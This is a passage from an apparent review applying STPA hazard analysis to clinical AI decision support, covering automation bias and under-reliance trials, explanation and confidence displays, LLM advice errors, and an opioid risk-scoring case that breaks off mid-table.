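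They list four losses: harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment decisions, loss of the clinician's trust in the software, and inaccurate or unreliable diagnoses. They also list five hazards: the clinician relies too heavily on the software, the clinician is averse to it, its explanations are inconsistent or unclear, communication between the clinician and the software breaks down, and the clinician's understanding does not match the software's output.

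The control structure has five control actions. The software provides a diagnosis, and a separate explanation module provides reasons for it. The clinician can request clarification, verifies the diagnosis and makes the final decision. Making verification a separate control action was a good choice, because a hospital can then ask when a clinician might skip it, rush it or do it after the decision. Many diagrams include checking only as an assumption about how careful people are.

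Hagiwara and colleagues derived 12 unsafe control actions (UCAs) and 22 loss scenarios from these actions. The software's unsafe control actions include giving a wrong or misleading diagnosis (UCA-2) and giving an incomplete or unclear explanation (UCA-8). The clinician's include failing to review the output adequately (UCA-10), relying on it without checking the reasoning or considering alternatives (UCA-11), and disregarding the software's recommendations entirely (UCA-12). In one loss scenario, the clinician misreads a technically correct explanation because it does not fit the way they think about the disease.

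The short description of UCA-12 omits the context that makes the action unsafe. Disregarding the software is right when the software is wrong, but unsafe when, for example, the software correctly identifies a melanoma that the clinician has taken for a harmless mole. UCA-11 also needs context, since accepting a diagnosis without checking it harms nobody that day if the diagnosis is correct. Both entries therefore depend on whether the software is right about this patient, which the clinician does not know.

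The loss scenarios fall into four areas: limits of the algorithm, limits of computing resources, gaps in interface design, and clinicians' trust. Hagiwara and colleagues focused on the interface and trust, and wrote six guidelines that they built into a prototype screen.

| Guideline | Unsafe control actions it addresses | Features of the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| G1: Make explanations clear | UCA-7, 8, 9 | Structured panels, simpler images, a summary by a language model |
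| G2: Show the software's status and reliability | UCA-2, 3, 4 | Status indicator, confidence score |
| G3: Offer explanation on demand | UCA-5, 6 | Buttons and queries for more detail |
| G4: Promote well-judged trust | UCA-10, 11, 12 | Prompts to reflect, reminders to verify |
| G5: Keep explanations consistent with each other | UCA-8 | Agreement score |
| G6: Limit mental load | UCA-6, 10 | Clean layout, details in stages, patient data alongside |

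A designer can trace any feature on the screen back to the unsafe action that justified it, which most lists of design advice don't allow. Tracing from unsafe actions to features works less well. UCA-1 has no guideline, and the guidelines for UCA-2, a wrong diagnosis, call for a status indicator and a confidence score. These might help the clinician catch the error, but they don't correct it, because the analysis set the algorithm aside.

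### Is heavy reliance a hazard or a cause of one?

The first hazard listed by Hagiwara and colleagues is "Clinician relies too heavily on CADx system (automation bias)", where CADx means computer-aided diagnosis software. Leveson and Thomas would almost certainly call this a cause, because it describes one part of the system rather than the whole. Their handbook gives "operator is distracted" as an example of a cause mistakenly listed as a hazard. They also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because it assumes what the analysis is meant to find out. "Too heavily" has the same weakness. Experiments on automation bias can measure how often clinicians accept wrong advice, but someone still has to decide how much acceptance is too much.

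Putting heavy reliance at the top of the analysis can also be defended. Hagiwara and colleagues drew their boundary around the clinician and the software, so heavy reliance is a state of the system they analysed. Screen designers can also influence reliance, whereas they can do nothing about the tumour. Rismani and colleagues made a similar choice for the newborn alarm, listing the physician's misunderstanding of the output as one of the hazards of clinical use. Putting reliance at the top also ensures that the team will discuss it.

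The handbook's version still works better, as the skin clinic example shows. Suppose the hazards were "a patient with melanoma goes without treatment" and "a patient without cancer has surgery". Heavy reliance on the software would then be one possible cause, along with aversion to it, a confusing explanation, and a clinician who checks the image carefully but makes the same mistake as the software. That clinician is neither relying too heavily on the software nor averse to it, so the missed melanoma does not clearly fall under any hazard on the published list.

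Defining hazards at the level of the patient also makes trade-offs visible. A prompt such as "are you sure you agree?" may both reduce reliance on the software and increase aversion to it. If the team treats these as separate hazards, it has no common measure for weighing the improvement in one against the worsening of the other. Treating both as causes of untreated melanoma and needless surgery would at least let the team ask which of those totals goes down. The published version is also somewhat circular, because UCA-11 is relying on the software without checking, and the hazard it would most naturally lead to is relying on the software too heavily.

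### Does agreement between explanations reveal a bad diagnosis?

Guideline G5 and its agreement score are based on an idea that Hagiwara and colleagues later tested. There are several methods for explaining what an image model responded to. If two of them give different explanations for the same diagnosis, perhaps the clinician should be more careful with it.

Hagiwara and colleagues used 40 test images from a public collection of moles and melanomas, and AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Two of the explanation methods, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, highlight the parts of the image that mattered most to the diagnosis. The researchers measured the agreement between the two methods as the area both highlighted divided by the area at least one highlighted, which is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. The mean over the 40 images was 0.13. Two regions of equal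 size would get that value if they shared a little under a quarter of each region's area.

The other two methods, TCAV and SHAP, rate the importance of concepts that a person could name. Cosine similarity measures how closely their lists of ratings point in the same direction, with 1 for perfect agreement. The mean similarity was 0.70, but it varied much more between images and was below 0.50 for some. The two measures have different scales, so the figures do not show how much better the concept methods agree.

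Hagiwara and colleagues visually inspected the images with low agreement and found that many had ambiguous or complex patterns. They conclude that disagreement is a meaningful sign of risk, but they do not report whether the classifier was wrong more often when the explanations disagreed. It should have been possible to check this, because the images came with annotations. They also point out that several methods can agree on an explanation when the diagnosis is wrong and disagree when it is right.

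The cut-off also makes the score hard to use. The paper treats agreement of 0.4 or less as low, but the highlighted regions had a mean agreement of 0.13 with a variance of 0.01, so at least four in five images must have scored below 0.4. A warning at that level would appear for most patients, and clinicians would probably learn to click past it.

In the paper's own example, the software classifies an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma with high confidence, and the low agreement score, 0.363, prompts the clinician to look again. The confidence score did not reveal the error, which supports the case for a second signal. But 0.363 is nearly three times the average for the test images, so the two methods agreed unusually well on a wrong diagnosis.

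No clinician took part in the evaluation, and the second look at the mole is hypothetical. Hagiwara and colleagues plan user studies. They acknowledge that two scores on one screen may add to the clinician's mental load, and that a clinician might read the language model's short summary and skip the explanations underneath it.

### When the advice is free text

An alarm either sounds or stays silent, so its control actions are easy to list. A language model's output is open-ended. Suppose a ward replaces its alarm with a language model, and the doctor reads: "Probable urinary infection with sepsis. Start a penicillin, repeat the blood tests in four hours, no need for intensive care." This message contains a diagnosis, a drug, a time for the next tests and a decision about intensive care. Each is a separate control action with its own unsafe contexts. For example, the penicillin is unsafe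 if the patient is allergic to it, and four hours is too long to wait if the patient is getting worse quickly.

A team can list the kinds of advice a model might give, such as drugs, doses, tests, referrals and reassurance, and go through the four types of unsafe control action for each, since it cannot list every possible sentence in advance. The list will need additions because new capabilities of a generative model can amount to new control actions, as Rismani and colleagues point out. For example, a model that the hospital bought to summarise notes might begin to suggest doses when a doctor asks.

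Omissions are harder to notice in text than in an alarm, since a fluent paragraph looks complete. The penicillin advice above does not mention allergies. *Doctor-R1* (2025) describes a language model trained to question patients and then advise them. Its most common failure was going on to diagnosis or treatment without asking about current medicines or allergies, or without ruling out an emergency when the symptoms were severe. A team could record this as a question not provided or as a diagnosis provided too early. The second is more useful because it gives the developers an order of steps to enforce. In training, the developers heavily penalized any response that failed on safety, however medically accurate it was. The paper reports a 125% reduction in unsafe responses, which cannot be literally right because a rate cannot fall by more than 100%.

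One document can also contain errors in opposite directions. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning, 256 from each of three sources. The potential for harm was high in 3.1% of DeepSeek's records (eight), 2% of ChatGPT's (five) and 0.8% of the physicians' (two). These counts are too small to give the exact ratios much weight. The kinds of error are more informative. Some records overstated how severe the poisoning was, which risks overtreatment, and others assigned critically ill patients to a lower level of nursing care or left out important examination findings. A single quality score per record would combine these errors, much as accuracy does for the alarm.

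Advice can also be unsafe because of how it is worded. The review *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* considers a design in which one model scores a scan and a language model explains the score to the clinician. Its main concern is that the language model will turn a score that separates patients only moderately well into a confident recommendation. In STPA's terms, the advice is "provided" with too much certainty. The review recommends keeping the scan, the numerical risk and any warnings about image quality visible. The prototype by Hagiwara and colleagues has the same weakness, since a smooth summary could hide the disagreement that the agreement score is meant to reveal.

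The same patient may also get different advice on two occasions. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) describes variable output and plausible but false statements as problems that existing regulation was not designed to handle. Because output varies, one safe answer in a given context is weak evidence that the next answer in that context will be safe, so testers need to run each case many times.

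Some unsafe control actions concern the software around the model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses language models to carry out hazard analysis. The tool is not used in patient care, but several of the problems would also apply in a hospital. The tool might fail to log a call to the model, attribute two documents to different model versions without anyone noticing, work from instructions that changed between runs, or follow a description that someone had tampered with. On a ward, without a log, nobody could later establish what advice the doctor had seen. Vendors and hospital IT staff are responsible for these control actions, and a diagram of only the doctor and the model could easily omit them.

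*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviews 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a language model inside the record system advised clinicians between July and September 2024. Physicians on the review panel judged that the model's guidance on managing the patient followed local guidelines in 1,455 encounters (99%), but they also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Only 14 encounters departed from the guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 with harmful advice were judged to follow them. Checking whether advice follows guidelines is therefore a poor substitute for checking it against a list of specific unsafe actions.

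Clinicians were there to catch harmful recommendations, but they included 67 of the model's 115 in their final notes. In 118 other encounters, the tool fully removed a risk that had been present in the clinician's first notes, so withdrawing the tool would leave some risks in place. A review of records cannot establish how many patients received the harmful treatment, but it does show that a hospital should not list "the clinician will check" as a safeguard without first measuring how often the clinician does.

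## Why clinicians follow wrong advice and dismiss right advice

The Kenyan clinicians presumably had reasons for keeping 67 harmful recommendations in their notes, and a hospital needs to know those reasons to prevent such mistakes. Teams look for them in the fourth step of STPA, when they write loss scenarios. For a human controller, a good scenario explains why the unsafe action seemed reasonable at the time. "The doctor made a mistake" is not much use as a scenario because it doesn't identify anything to change.

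*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025), an MIT master's thesis, describes a nurse in a Tennessee hospital who gave a patient the wrong drug before a scan in 2017, and the patient died. The drug cabinet had been through a hazard analysis and the nurse had years of training. But the unit was badly short of staff, the nurse was filling in on unfamiliar work, and nobody had looked as closely at how the nurse and cabinet would work together under those conditions. The managers faced much less scrutiny than the nurse, who was criminally charged.

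### Four causes of a bad decision

Suppose the software on the hypothetical ward now recommends treatment as well as sounding an alarm. One night it recommends a litre and a half of fluid for a patient with sepsis and a failing heart. The doctor orders it, and the fluid collects in the patient's lungs. Later that night the alarm correctly sounds for a patient who had an operation the day before, but the doctor dismisses it and orders no antibiotic.

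| Cause | Accepting the wrong dose | Dismissing the right alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief about the patient | The doctor thinks the blood pressure is low for lack of fluid, when the heart is pumping poorly. | The doctor thinks the fever is normal after an operation. |
| Wrong belief about the tool | The doctor assumes the software has used the heart scan, which it never receives. | The doctor thinks the alarm reacts only to fever, when the score rose because of the patient's breathing. |
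| Missing or late feedback | The patient's breathing worsens within the hour, but the next check is four hours away. | The blood result that would reveal the infection stays in the laboratory until morning. |
| Decision rule shaped by workload or liability | With six patients waiting, the doctor accepts any dose that isn't obviously wrong, and a recommended dose is easier to defend. | The doctor acts on an alarm only if the patient looks ill, because a needless antibiotic has to be justified in writing. |

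The cause in one row might be enough to produce the harm, but several could easily apply at once, and their remedies differ. Sending the heart scan to the software corrects the doctor's belief about the tool but doesn't shorten the four-hour gap between checks. Retraining the doctor would mostly help with the first row.

The rules in the last row are reasonable. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, fewer than one alarm in five was for a patient with untreated sepsis, so a doctor who wanted some other sign before acting would usually have been right. A team that records only "doctor ignores alarm" would miss that the doctor learned to do so from the alarm's past performance.

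### What the human-factors extensions add

The four types of unsafe control action apply equally to a valve and a surgeon. Harrington leaves the first three steps almost unchanged and adds to the fourth, using a scheme by John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook. Under this scheme, the team writes four broad scenarios for every unsafe control action. For the missing antibiotic, they would be:

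- The feedback shows that the patient has sepsis, and the doctor still doesn't order the drug.
- The feedback does not show that the patient has sepsis.
- The doctor orders the drug, but the order never reaches the nurse.
- The order reaches the nurse, but the patient still doesn't get the drug.

Harrington adapts Thomas's general model of a controller to people. Unlike software, a person can't use every piece of data they receive and has to choose what to attend to. A person's process model, which Harrington calls a mental model, comes from training and experience. Goals, which can change during a shift, take the place of a machine's modes.

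Harrington then supplies templates with blanks for the team to fill in. In one, a controller is supposed to verify an input but so rarely finds an error that they skip the check to save time. In another, a controller believes that two inputs come from different sources when they share one. For example, a doctor might see a high risk score and a red banner and take them as two separate signs of sepsis, although the same model produced both.

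Megan France extended STPA to the person operating the system. Harrington's later templates also cover managers and organisations, such as a hospital manager who knows the ward is short of nurses but has no authority to hire any.

The screen itself can also mislead. In *Extending STPA to Improve the Analysis of User Interface Software*, Masci, Zhang and colleagues turned published principles of screen design into further causes to look for, such as inconsistent feedback. They tested this on an experimental radiotherapy machine that other researchers had already analysed with standard STPA, using the same design documents, and found all the earlier problems and some new ones. One new problem was that a "patient not ready" alert appeared on the main console but not on the remote one, so an operator at the remote console might start treatment too soon. An independent team might find a smaller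 difference between the methods, because Masci and colleagues ran the comparison themselves when the earlier analysis was already in print.

These extensions mainly help teams without a psychologist by suggesting causes they might not think of. They don't add new types of unsafe action and, like standard STPA, they give no rates. A team could write one scenario in which the doctor trusts the software too much and another in which the doctor trusts it too little, but it would need experiments to tell which deserves more attention.

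### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking. Researchers can measure it by planting errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

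Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on a physician who read a wrong answer was probably larger.

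Every physician in the trial could get advice, so the 14-point difference includes both the harm from wrong advice and the loss of the good advice that the other group had. Other studies compare wrong advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help. *From model failure to system harm* summarises a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

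The largest drop in accuracy comes from an older mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

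People may defer to other people much as they defer to machines. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians read chest X-rays with advice labelled as coming from an AI system or a human radiologist. Physicians at all levels of expertise were susceptible to wrong advice, and the experiment doesn't establish that the AI label made this worse in general.

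Trials that plant errors show clinicians wrong advice much more often than a good product would. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), and diagnoses improved with AI more often than they got worse. The planted-error trials therefore estimate the effect of wrong advice when it occurs, and a hospital has to multiply that effect by its own tool's error rate. But a low error rate gives doctors little reason to keep checking the tool, because they almost never see it fail.

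### Experiments where good advice went unused

The opposite problem, under-reliance, gets less attention. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study in which 101 American generalist physicians wrote management plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Each physician worked on two cases with conventional resources only, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had rated the possible actions in each case for benefit and harm.

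Physicians' plans scored higher with AI than without it, but still lower than those many AI systems produced alone. Physicians who used the AI exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had included everything GPT-5.4 suggested, even its mistakes, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's own advice. The scoring favours completeness, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a generalist may not consider part of the answer. The scores therefore probably overstate the under-reliance somewhat.

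*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from an earlier trial. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which physicians improved with AI but again did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more likely to follow wrong advice. A hospital that gives the final check to its most senior doctors may therefore follow less wrong advice but dismiss more correct advice.

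Time pressure also seems to make clinicians more likely to accept advice in some cases and to reject it in others. *MDEF-AI* lists it among the main causes of automation bias and links heavy mental load to greater reliance on AI. But *SimClinician* (2025) cites research in which physicians under load were more likely to reject an algorithm's advice. Perhaps busy people do whatever is quickest, whether that is dismissing an alarm with one tap or accepting a finished treatment plan that saves ten minutes of writing.

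There is less evidence on how liability affects clinicians. According to *SimClinician*, professionals who fear for their reputation often resist AI advice even when it is correct. Fear of a lawsuit could have the same effect, or it could lead a doctor to follow the software because rejecting its advice would be harder to explain in court.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which physicians both followed wrong advice and dismissed right advice. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. None of the model's errors were planted. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their initial answers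 and changed 23 from right to wrong.

| Situation | Physician thought a source supported the model | Physician thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a source appeared to support the model's answer, physicians abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers. When no source did, they rejected nearly all of the model's errors but also two thirds of its useful corrections. The sources may not have caused all of this difference, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random, and physicians already inclined to believe the model may have judged its sources more favorably.

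Deferring to a supported answer was usually right, since the model was correct in 121 of the 144 decisions in the first column (84%). Physicians who always switched would have done better overall than physicians who never switched. This success makes the habit of deferring hard to train away.

### What "the clinician makes the final decision" assumes

Hospitals and vendors often rely on the clinician's final decision as the safeguard against wrong advice. This works only if the clinician has time to check the advice, information that does not come from the tool, and authority to refuse.

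Physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and planted errors still lowered their scores, so time alone was evidently not enough to prevent this. Time is also scarce on a ward. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 135 alarms in the earlier example would take one doctor more than 22 hours.

Independent information is harder to get than it looks. Chanda's physicians could read the cited sources, but the tool that gave the answer had also chosen those sources, so reading them was a less independent check than examining the patient or searching the literature themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. Doctors may also not learn from their mistakes, because *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* points out that they often never find out whether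 a diagnosis was right.

The evidence on authority is the weakest of the three. Participants in these experiments could freely reject any advice, and many still accepted wrong answers, so being free to refuse does not guarantee that people will. The experiments can't show how many more would accept wrong answers if refusing meant filling in a form or contradicting a hospital rule. *From model failure to system harm* cites recent work arguing that clinicians can provide meaningful oversight only if they have the knowledge to judge the advice, mental space to think, authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene.

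### When human review does catch errors

Doctors can do much better than the advice they get. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a model that recommends fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The model finds similar past patients and recommends the treatment that was followed by the fewest deaths. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but not in several kinds of complex case.

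Sivaraman and colleagues then gave complex cases to 228 American critical care physicians, who chose among 14 to 16 treatments. A panel of five specialists had rated every option without seeing the model's output. Physicians who saw the single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% without advice, but this difference could be due to chance. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time.

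Physicians did this mainly by adjusting the advice. One might accept the recommended fluid but change the vasopressor. When the advice was poor, physicians who chose a treatment one step away from it did far better than those who chose a very different one. The categories "advice followed" and "advice rejected" are therefore too crude for a hospital's records, because a useful response may fit neither.

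Physicians showed automation bias here too. Those who received advice chose the exact recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for those who did not, and this increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor.

Several conditions probably helped. The physicians were specialists, most with long experience, and the written cases gave them findings from physical examinations and scans that the model did not use. They could also partly correct a treatment, which is impossible with a yes-or-no alarm. Time was probably less important, since the median decision took 106 seconds. Because the experiment varied only the form of the advice, it cannot establish how much each of these conditions contributed.

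Chanda's results are consistent with this, since physicians kept 23 of 25 correct answers when they saw no support for the model's wrong answer. Training may matter too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised study of breast imaging with 20 residents, found that those with more training had far lower odds of being misled (odds ratio 0.09), but the study is too small to establish the size of the effect.

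In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, researchers could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. They took this as evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. The finding is reassuring about copying, but it does not show that doctors catch the chatbot's errors, because doctors who never read its output would produce the same result.

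### Explanations, confidence signals and second looks

The most popular remedy is to add explanations to the software's advice. In the study of 457 clinicians, image-based explanations did not significantly protect them from wrong advice, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites a clinician study in which explanations improved decisions overall. *AI Watchdog* (2026) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. An outline around a suspicious mole, for example, may not make it any quicker to tell whether the mole is cancer.

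An explanation can also improve average accuracy without helping people recognise wrong advice. In an experiment on advice in general, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares a plain recommendation with a fuller display that breaks the advice down by type of data and adds explanations. The advice was correct in 75% of trials. With the fuller display, participants agreed with the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. They followed correct advice 77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%, and overrode wrong advice 35.4% of the time, down from 43.8%.

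Because most of the advice was correct, appropriate decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. At the same rates of agreement, the fuller display would do more harm than good if less than about 47% of the advice were correct. Even a tool that is excellent on average can fall below that level on difficult patients, as the sepsis model did in Sivaraman's complex cases.

Less prescriptive advice did not help those physicians either. Those who saw two or three options to consider chose optimal treatments 47.9% of the time, and those who saw options to avoid did so 42.9% of the time, about the same as physicians with no advice. Some were frustrated by conflicting options with similar confidence, and the warnings steered others away from good treatments.

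There is better evidence for showing a confidence signal. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, six written cases and planted errors in three of them. One group saw only ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't separate the effect of showing the test accuracy from that of the traffic light.

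The traffic light averaged ratings from three language models of different families, so it was closer to a second opinion than to a measure of the model's own confidence. Planted errors are a favourable test for it, because the researchers put them into one model's answer and there was no reason to expect the other models to make the same errors. If all the models make the same mistake, for example because their training data included the same outdated guideline, that mistake could get a green light.

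Another approach is to make doctors commit to their own answer before they see the advice. According to *AI Watchdog*, such forced pauses reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations in simple one-off tasks, but three versions failed in a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants. The physicians in Chanda's study wrote down their own answers first and still abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when the model's sources looked convincing.

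*Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes combining independent judgments from the person and the model instead of showing the person the model's advice. This prevents the doctor from deferring to the model, but it also removes the chance to reconsider, which probably helped Sivaraman's physicians turn poor recommendations into better treatments.

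## A full worked example: opioid risk scores in prescription monitoring

In the experiments on wrong advice, a physician's decision in one case had no effect on later ones. But when a doctor refuses to prescribe an opioid, the refusal changes the record that software will use to calculate the patient's next risk score. Opioids such as oxycodone relieve severe pain, but they can cause addiction, and an overdose can stop a person's breathing. A doctor can do harm either by prescribing them or by refusing to.

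In *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2022) applied STPA to a risk score for opioid prescriptions in a two-week sprint. They had no access to a real scoring system or its data, so they analysed a hypothetical one based on state manuals, pharmacy procedures, training documents and other researchers' reconstructions of similar models. Jatho and colleagues published an extended version in 2023.

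### The databases and the score

All 50 states have a prescription drug monitoring program, to which pharmacies report the controlled drugs they dispense. According to *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic* (2025), many states originally designed these programs to help police investigate drug offences, and public health use became common later.

The most widely used score comes with NarxCare, a product of Bamboo Health, formerly Appriss Health. A doctor who opens it sees a coloured graph of the patient's prescriptions, lists of prescribers and pharmacies, and several scores. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions* describes the main one, the Overdose Risk Score, as a number from 000 to 999 that a logistic regression calculates from ten inputs in the state database. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight learned from past records, adds the results and converts the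 total to a fixed scale. About 90% of patients score below 400. Three other scores, for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, compare the patient's use with other patients' in the state by rank.

The screen can also show simple warning flags. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) lists three standard ones. One appears if a patient has had more than five prescribers of controlled drugs within a year, and another if more than four pharmacies have dispensed such drugs to the patient within 90 days. The third concerns high doses over two years, measured in morphine milligram equivalents, a unit for comparing doses of different opioids.

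In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) summarise how the company says it trained the Overdose Risk Score. The company compared more than 5,000 people from one Midwestern state whose autopsies had established an unintentional overdose with 500,000 patients of matching age and gender who had received controlled drugs and had not died of an overdose. The inputs include total doses over one and two years, the number of different prescribers over 180 days and over two years, and the number of pharmacies.

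### From thirty losses to ten hazards

Jatho and colleagues chose patients as the main stakeholders, followed by doctors and pharmacists. They used a published classification of harms from algorithms to list about 30 losses. These include obvious ones, such as death and untreated pain, and ones that are easier to miss, such as a pharmacist turning a patient away, a doctor losing a licence, or an employer obtaining the score.

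They then reduced the list to five losses: death, injury or disability; unequal benefits or harms; social or economic injury; damage to the quality of health care; and coerced criminality or unsafe treatment. The last covers patients who buy drugs illegally because they cannot get treatment. Grouping the losses made the analysis manageable, but it put untreated pain and death in the same category. A team that wanted to weigh untreated pain against overdose would have to separate them again.

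From these losses the team derived ten hazards:

1. A doctor prescribes too much.
2. A doctor prescribes too little.
3. The patient's score is too high or too low.
4. Someone leaks the score.
5. The data are faulty or biased.
6. A doctor abandons the patient.
7. The patient does not get the most effective treatment.
8. The patient gives up on the medical system.
9. The score produces too many false positives.
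10. The score produces too many false negatives.

Only the leaked score is linked to all five losses. Under the STPA handbook's definition of a hazard, several of the others are causes, including the biased data and both kinds of error. If a patient's score is wrongly high and the doctor stops prescribing, that one event could appear on the list as a wrong score, a false positive, under-prescribing and abandonment. The team therefore found fewer than ten separate dangers.

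### Two control loops out of seven

The team drew the scoring algorithm as a controller with patients, doctors and pharmacists below it. The algorithm gives each patient a score and tracks how much each doctor prescribes. Doctors who exceed a threshold get a warning letter and, where state law requires it, are reported to law enforcement. Pharmacists must consider the score before filling a prescription, and they can refuse to fill it.

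The feedback arrows carry data back to the algorithm. The team's list of this data includes prescriptions, diagnoses, choice of doctor and pharmacy, arrest history, method of payment and prescriptions for pets, and ends with a question mark. Bamboo Health states that NarxCare uses only data from the state programs, has never contained criminal history or medical claims, and does not consider payment method. But the *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019) states that the data behind its predictive scores may include medical claims, health records and criminal justice data. The sheet could be describing an option that no state took up. Either way, an outside team couldn't determine which inputs the algorithm used.

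Jatho and colleagues identified seven main control loops and analysed the two they found most interesting, patient care and the developers' decisions about data. They left out the loop in which the program monitors the doctor, which is unfortunate because the 2023 version explains refusals partly by pressure from that monitoring. A doctor whose patients have high scores on average may turn away another high-scoring patient to keep the average from rising, regardless of what the patient needs.

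### The row for the risk score

The patient-care table has one control action, providing the risk score. The team asked when it would be hazardous to withhold the score, to provide it, or to provide one that is too low or too high.

| The score is | Hazards the team listed |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The score defaults to zero, and a doctor may prescribe too much for a patient who is susceptible to addiction. |
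| Given | The doctor abandons the patient, the patient does not get the most effective treatment, or the patient gives up on the medical system. |
| Too low | The doctor prescribes too much. The score is wrong and adds to the false negatives. |
| Too high | The doctor prescribes too little, abandons the patient or gives less effective treatment, or the patient gives up. The score is wrong and adds to the false positives. |

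The second row is the most interesting because it does not depend on any error. A patient with cancer may have a high score because the patient does take high doses, and a new doctor may see the score and decline to take over the prescriptions. The row lacks the context that a well-formed entry needs. With that context, it would read, "The program provides a high score when the doctor does not know that the patient has cancer." Prescription databases generally lack diagnoses, so a state could act on that entry by adding the diagnosis to the patient's record.

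The team marked timing as not applicable, which seems hasty. If a patient filled a prescription yesterday and the pharmacy has not yet reported it, today's score is out of date, and a second doctor may prescribe the same drug.

The table also contains no unsafe control action by a doctor or pharmacist. Refusal appears only as a hazard that follows from the score. A separate row for it might read: "The pharmacist does not dispense an opioid when the patient has severe pain and no other treatment." The team instead reached refusals through a suggestion to reverse the arrows and ask how the people under control might change their behaviour to influence whoever monitors them. It suggested this because, under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

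### Decisions about data, and why "too long" became "too much"

Jatho and colleagues also applied STPA to the building of the model. They drew the developers as a controller, as Rismani and colleagues later did for the newborn sepsis alarm. Jatho and colleagues drew each phase of development as a controlled process, and their table for the first phase lists five decisions as control actions.

| Decision | Hazards if made badly | Too little | Too much |
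|---|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | Wrong scores, biased data | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Define the objective the model is trained on | All except a leaked score | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Select or omit datasets | All except a leaked score | Not applicable | Not applicable |
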